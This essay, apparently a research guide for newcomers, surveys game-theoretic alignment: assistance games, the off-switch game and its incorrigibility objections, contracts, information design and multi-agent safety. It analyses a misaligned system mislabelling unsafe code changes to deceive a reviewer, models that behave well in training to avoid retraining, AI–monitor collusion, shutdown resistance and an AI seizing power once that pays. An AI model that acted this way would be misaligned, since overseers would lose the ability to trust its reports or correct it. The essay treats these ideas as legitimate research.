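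The solution adapts a known matrix multiplication algorithm, built from a small algebraic identity, to skip unnecessary steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this kind of approach with other identities, without success. Shyan Akmal, one of Vassilevska Williams's doctoral students, had tried a few more, and nobody had touched his notes since March 2023. The approach worked once someone tried the identity in a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith. A newcomer who had heard only that experts had tried the approach and failed would have had good reason to avoid it.

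Vassilevska Williams later gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper on related conjectures to two Claude models less advanced than the one behind the discovery. Each refuted the related conjectures in under half an hour, then found the key step for 3SUM and shortest paths in under an hour. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three attempts, and in one attempt the model concluded that the approach probably wouldn't work.

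By then she knew which paper contained the missing ingredient, so the models had an advantage that nobody had in 2023. Even so, the experiment shows how useful unpublished notes on a failure can be. It also shows that an AI agent's failure can be weak evidence against an idea, because the agent may have needed only one more hint to succeed.

### Ideas that gain least

Cheap automated trials help most with alignment ideas that have a benchmark or a proof a computer can check, and least where nobody can score the result. Chen and colleagues give the examples of supervising AI on work that people can't judge and getting a model to reveal what it knows. New or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. In agent foundations, a computer can check a theorem about a definition of agency, but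 not whether the definition captures what matters.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest looking for substitute tasks with known answers. For example, a researcher could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can already check, and see whether a new method of supervision helps the non-experts. The researcher could also use finished research projects that are too recent to be in the model's training data.

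A newcomer whose idea has no metric could spend the first two weeks testing one. They might ask two experts to grade the same twenty outputs separately. If the grades hardly agree, the newcomer should fix the metric before running a thousand trials.

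## Game-theoretic alignment worked through

Game-theoretic alignment treats AI systems and people as players who respond to one another, and looks for rules or incentives that make good behaviour an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The direction looks quiet in the counts by Delaney and colleagues and by Arb Research, but the label covers at least five kinds of work:

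- Assistance games: an AI helps a person whose goal it has to work out.
- Mechanism design and contracts: a designer chooses rules or payments that give self-interested players a reason to do what the designer wants.
- Information design: a better-informed player decides what to reveal, and the designer tries to get it to reveal more.
- Open-source game theory: the players are programs that can read each other's code before they act.
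- Multi-agent safety: many AI systems act together and may cause harm that none would cause alone, for instance by colluding.

Their histories differ, so a newcomer should ask about each one separately why it is quiet, or whether it is quiet at all.

### Work under another name

Cai, Zhao and colleagues found in their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) that a good deal of game theory has moved into the ordinary training of language models. Developers often train a model on human comparisons by first giving each possible answer a score. This fails when preferences run in a circle. If 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

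A game between two copies of the model still has a solution. Each copy gives an answer, and the copy whose answer people prefer wins. A copy that gives each of the three answers a third of the time will win half its games against any opponent, so no opponent can exploit it. Cai and colleagues name thirteen training methods that treat alignment as a two-player game of this kind. Someone who searched only for "game-theoretic alignment" could easily miss them.

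The guarantee covers only what people prefer when they compare answers. If they tend to prefer flattering mistakes, the model that wins the game will be good at flattery. Cai and colleagues also point out that the theory is much stronger for learning from preferences than for simulated societies of AI agents, where the word "game" may suggest more mathematical support than there is.

### What 53 experts thought

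O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part. Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas by the product of the two average ratings and left out the other 29 because too few people had rated them.

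The table shows the areas closest to game-theoretic alignment, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) |
| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) |
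| Human–AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) |

Between four and seven people rated each area, so the exact ranks mean very little. If one person had rated mechanism design two points higher on both questions, it would have ranked 48th instead of 64th. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to dismiss, because all six areas the survey grouped under multi-agent interactions finished in the top 18, and the raters of multi-agent security agreed unusually closely.

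The respondents chose which fields they knew well enough to rate. People tend to overrate their own field, so a low score from these respondents deserves more attention than the same score from outsiders. They mainly doubted the importance of mechanism design. They thought progress on it was about as achievable as progress in many higher-ranked areas, but were less convinced it would prevent a disaster. The survey's definition of importance may explain part of this, since a fairer way to combine what different users want could be valuable without saving a hundred lives. The entry also combined incentives and voting theory with research on how AI agents develop a shared language, so nobody can tell which of these the raters doubted.

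The survey had no entry for assistance games. Human–AI collaboration is the nearest, and it is too broad to say much about them.

### A robot that waits for permission

Assistance games have the clearest record. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot lacks only information, whereas the employee in economists' usual employer-employee problem also has their own desires.

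This gives the human a reason to teach. In a version of their example, a woman makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she thinks only of her own work, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that she likes both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

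The same four researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows the expected value of acting and of waiting.

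| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is never wrong | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. So an uncertain robot has its own reason not to disable its off switch. With a fallible person and equal stakes on both sides, the robot waits only if it thinks the person is less likely than itself to be wrong. Sometimes everyone would want the robot not to wait, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler tries to switch it off.

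### The published objections

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a programming error can remove the robot's reason to obey. In its example, there is a 10% chance that a wrong sign in the code makes the robot count a loss of 50 as a gain. This loss is possible in half of all cases. A robot with the error ignores the order to shut down, because every goal it considers possible makes carrying on look good. The error and the possible loss occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.9.

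A robot hard-wired to obey the shutdown command does better in the same example, earning 0.9 on average. But Carey also shows that a faulty robot may then try to avoid receiving the command. By 2018 the point was well enough known that *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentioned a debate over whether learning from shutdown was a feature or a bug.

The objection called "fully updated deference" applies even to a robot that is programmed correctly. The robot learns what people want by watching them, and as its confidence rises from 70% to 99%, it stops deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown even while it is still unsure, because staying on lets it finish learning and then act. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite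 colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot which has correctly learned what people want *should* overrule their mistakes. On this view, the danger comes only from leaving people's real goal off the robot's list of possible goals, an error like the one Carey described. The reply is right about the source of the danger, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, so the objection still stands for a very powerful AI. It matters much less for an assistant that people can easily retrain and that can't resist.

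Outsiders can read these arguments largely because a rival organisation wanted them written. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's work and itself made the argument about fully updated deference against the Berkeley centre where much of the work on assistance games took place.

### Why hardly anyone built one

The published objections concern powerful AI, so they don't explain why few people used assistance games to train ordinary assistants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had "largely dismissed" assistance games in complex settings because two practical problems looked insurmountable. The assistant has to plan while unsure of its goal, which takes an enormous amount of computing, and it needs a model of how people will respond to what it does.

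Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues had made some progress earlier. Their 2018 paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation required by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. But the games researchers could solve remained tiny, mostly with about ten possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues moved to Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help without seeing it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks placed on a guess are wrong. The new algorithm separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible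 actions.

With a simulated person, the resulting assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved four actions. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also noticed that the new assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the other misplaced blocks.

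This largely answers the practical objection, at least for a game of this size. It provides almost no evidence about fully updated deference, because the designers gave the assistant a correct way to score any plan and trained it on similar houses, so its list of possible goals included everyone's real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full training on human feedback, which they thought hard to adapt to Minecraft.

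They suggest trying assistance games on language models by having one model play a user with a hidden task. The assistant would talk to this simulated user, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way should have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. A small version of this experiment, compared with ordinary training on human feedback, would be a good first project for a newcomer.

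Theorists have also returned to the subject. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant with no shared language to learn to communicate by watching each other. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the human's first action can reveal the goal if both sides treat it as a message. They tested this on a simple block-building task.

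### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

Within game-theoretic alignment, economists have the biggest head start on contracts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has invited alignment researchers to build on economists' work. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which sets out the problems it wants solved, includes a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do. Carroll showed that the employer's best guarantee comes from a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

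Suppose the employer knows of one method that produces 100 and costs the worker 20 in effort. With a half share, the worker would gain 50 − 20 = 30. The worker may know other methods, but will choose one only if it gains them at least 30. Their half of the output must then be at least 30, so the employer's half is also at least 30. The employer can work this out without knowing the other methods.

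A fee of 50 for any output of at least 50 has no such guarantee. A worker who knows an effortless way to produce exactly 50 will use it and collect the whole 50, leaving the employer with nothing.

This looks promising for AI, since developers often can't list everything a capable system might do. But Carroll's result assumes that no action can do the employer serious harm. Suppose a worker finds an effortless gamble with a 60% chance of producing 200 and a 40% chance of destroying 1,000. The worker gets half of any gain and can't pay for the damage, so they expect 60 from the gamble, twice as much as from the known method. The employer expects to lose 340. AISI doesn't want to assume that an AI has no such actions, and asks for the best contract when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful.

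Mechanism design also deals with people who have different aims for the same model. Suppose several groups say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. A group that wants 6 has a reason to ask for 10 if it expects the others to ask for less. If the developer uses the middle request instead, exaggerating can't bring the result closer to what the group wants. Cai and colleagues review recent work on getting people to truthfully report the preferences used to train a model. Getting truthful reports is much harder when people disagree about many things at once.

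Suppose a newcomer thinks the field is equally likely to have overlooked contracts for AI or quietly rejected them. If an informed funder would ask for work on an overlooked topic with probability 0.3 and on a rejected one with probability 0.1, AISI's call raises the chance that contracts were overlooked from 50% to 75%. If low importance scores from O'Brien's respondents are twice as likely for a rejected topic as for an overlooked one, the low scores they gave reduce that chance to 60%. These probabilities are guesses, but the two pieces of evidence clearly support opposite conclusions.

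AISI's call shows interest but not activity, because it lists problems without naming who won funding to work on them. The awards and what the winners published would be much better evidence of activity, so a newcomer should look those up before deciding how much room is left.

### What a deceptive adviser would reveal

AISI also wants work on information design. A well-known 2011 model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow shows why it could matter. In a version for AI, 30% of the code changes a system proposes are safe. A reviewer who can't check them accepts any change that is at least 50% likely to be safe. If the system labels its changes honestly, the reviewer accepts the safe 30%.

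A misaligned system could label all the safe changes "safe", along with three in seven of the unsafe ones. It would then label 60% of its changes "safe", and half of those would be unsafe. The reviewer accepts every change labeled "safe", even if she knows exactly how the system chooses its labels. She has no better policy unless she can change the rules.

AISI asks whether people can get more information from such a system by restricting what it may say. Debate is one such restriction, since an opponent can answer back. AISI also points out that, unlike in ordinary economics, developers can retrain an AI after seeing what it reveals. A system that knows this may behave well in training to avoid being changed. A theory made for lobbyists or salespeople would need to include that possibility.

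Information design has received little attention in alignment, most likely because the people who know it best work in economics departments. Nothing in AISI's list suggests anyone has tried it on AI and found it fails. An economist who learned to run experiments on language models could probably do something useful fairly soon, for example by testing whether a model that gains from deceiving a reviewer labels its work roughly as the theory predicts.

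### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's code. A player can then submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both cooperate, and if one submits anything else, the other's program defects.

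One extra space in the code would break the agreement, so theorists look for programs that can recognise a cooperative partner without an exact match. AISI points newcomers to a list of open problems that Andrew Critch and colleagues published in 2022. Two AI systems that can prove their intentions to each other might keep a peace agreement, but an AI and its monitor might also use that ability to agree to hide something from people.

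The main obstacle is that modern AI systems are much harder to read than short programs. Someone who has all the billions of numbers in a language model still can't tell from them what it will do, and another model can't reliably do it either. A model could show its written reasoning instead, but this may be incomplete or misleading. Open-source game theory therefore looks blocked for now. Small theoretical results are still possible, but applying them depends on better ways to verify what a model will do.

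### Many systems at once

Multi-agent safety is the easiest part to classify, because we now know why it has been small. Companies had weak incentives to work on it, and until recently few AI agents that could interact were in use. Both the need for this work and its funding have grown. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a long report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which divides the ways multi-agent systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

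Funders now use that report as a guide. AISI recommends it to applicants, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, cites it in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, when asking for work on interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences wants to know when agents learn to coordinate against their overseers, which tests would detect this, and whether several harmless systems could be dangerous together.

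So the small headcount in 2025 is weak evidence about whether the ideas are good. A newcomer would be joining a growing area that already has shared terms and open problems. With others joining too, arriving early would probably give them less of an advantage than the 2024 figures suggested.

### Objections to the whole area

Game theory usually assumes players who pursue their aims well, and language models may not, as Guan and Hou's debate experiment suggested. AISI has asked for theories of players with limited reasoning to address this problem. People don't fit the usual assumptions either, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when they modelled human builders. Models that maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of real players finished 26%, and it produced the best assistants. The objection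 is therefore a reason to build better models of the players, and it is strongest against results that nobody has tested on real players.

A designer may not know what an AI wants, or whether it wants anything. Carroll's contract works even when the worker's options are unknown, but the worker has to care about being paid. Developers can give a model reward during training without knowing what the trained model will care about afterwards, as Turner came to accept in his work on impact measures. Schmidt Sciences asks when "goal" is even the right word, since a model's behaviour may come from shortcuts or from a role a prompt has given it. This is a serious problem for contracts and information design, but less serious for research on collusion, where an experimenter can observe what agents do together without deciding what they want.

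Some researchers argue that developers should learn to make one AI do what its user intends before anyone works on rules for a society of AIs. But two systems can each serve their owner faithfully and still harm other people, for instance if two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high. The argument also doesn't apply to assistance games, which concern one system and its user. The case for putting single-system alignment first was stronger when few agents were in use.

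The hardest objection to answer is that a stable equilibrium can be bad for people, and a good one may not last if the AI gains power. Suppose an AI gains 100 from trading with people and would gain 80 from seizing what they own. Peace is then an equilibrium. If machines later replace the workers the AI depended on, seizing everything might be worth 120, and the peace would end even though nobody's goals had changed. People could use their early advantage to write rules that penalize aggression, but contract theory doesn't guarantee that those rules would work against an AI that may become much stronger than their enforcers.

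### A verdict for each part

The percentages in the table are rough judgements of how likely each explanation for low activity is to be mostly right. They don't give the chance that the research will succeed.

| Part | Most likely explanation | Confidence | Advice to a newcomer | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Researchers thought them impractical, and openly disputed their use for very powerful AI | 80% | Try them on language models, but don't rely on them for shutdown | A fair comparison in which ordinary training does as well, or a robot that defers even when the true goal is missing from its list |
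| Mechanism design and contracts | Mostly overlooked, with some informed doubt about importance | 60% | Spend a few weeks adding one catastrophic action to a known result | A proof that no useful contract survives such an action, or a larger survey with equally low scores |
| Information design | Overlooked because the experts are in economics | 65% | Start now, ideally with an economist | Reports from people who tried it on language models and gave up |
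| Open-source game theory | Blocked by the difficulty of verifying what a model will do | 70% | Work on verification, or on theory with modest expectations | A reliable way for one AI system to check another's intentions |
| Multi-agent safety | Overlooked until recently, and now growing | 85% | Join an existing group and choose a specific problem | Funders withdrawing after poor results, or evidence that well-aligned systems rarely cause harm together |
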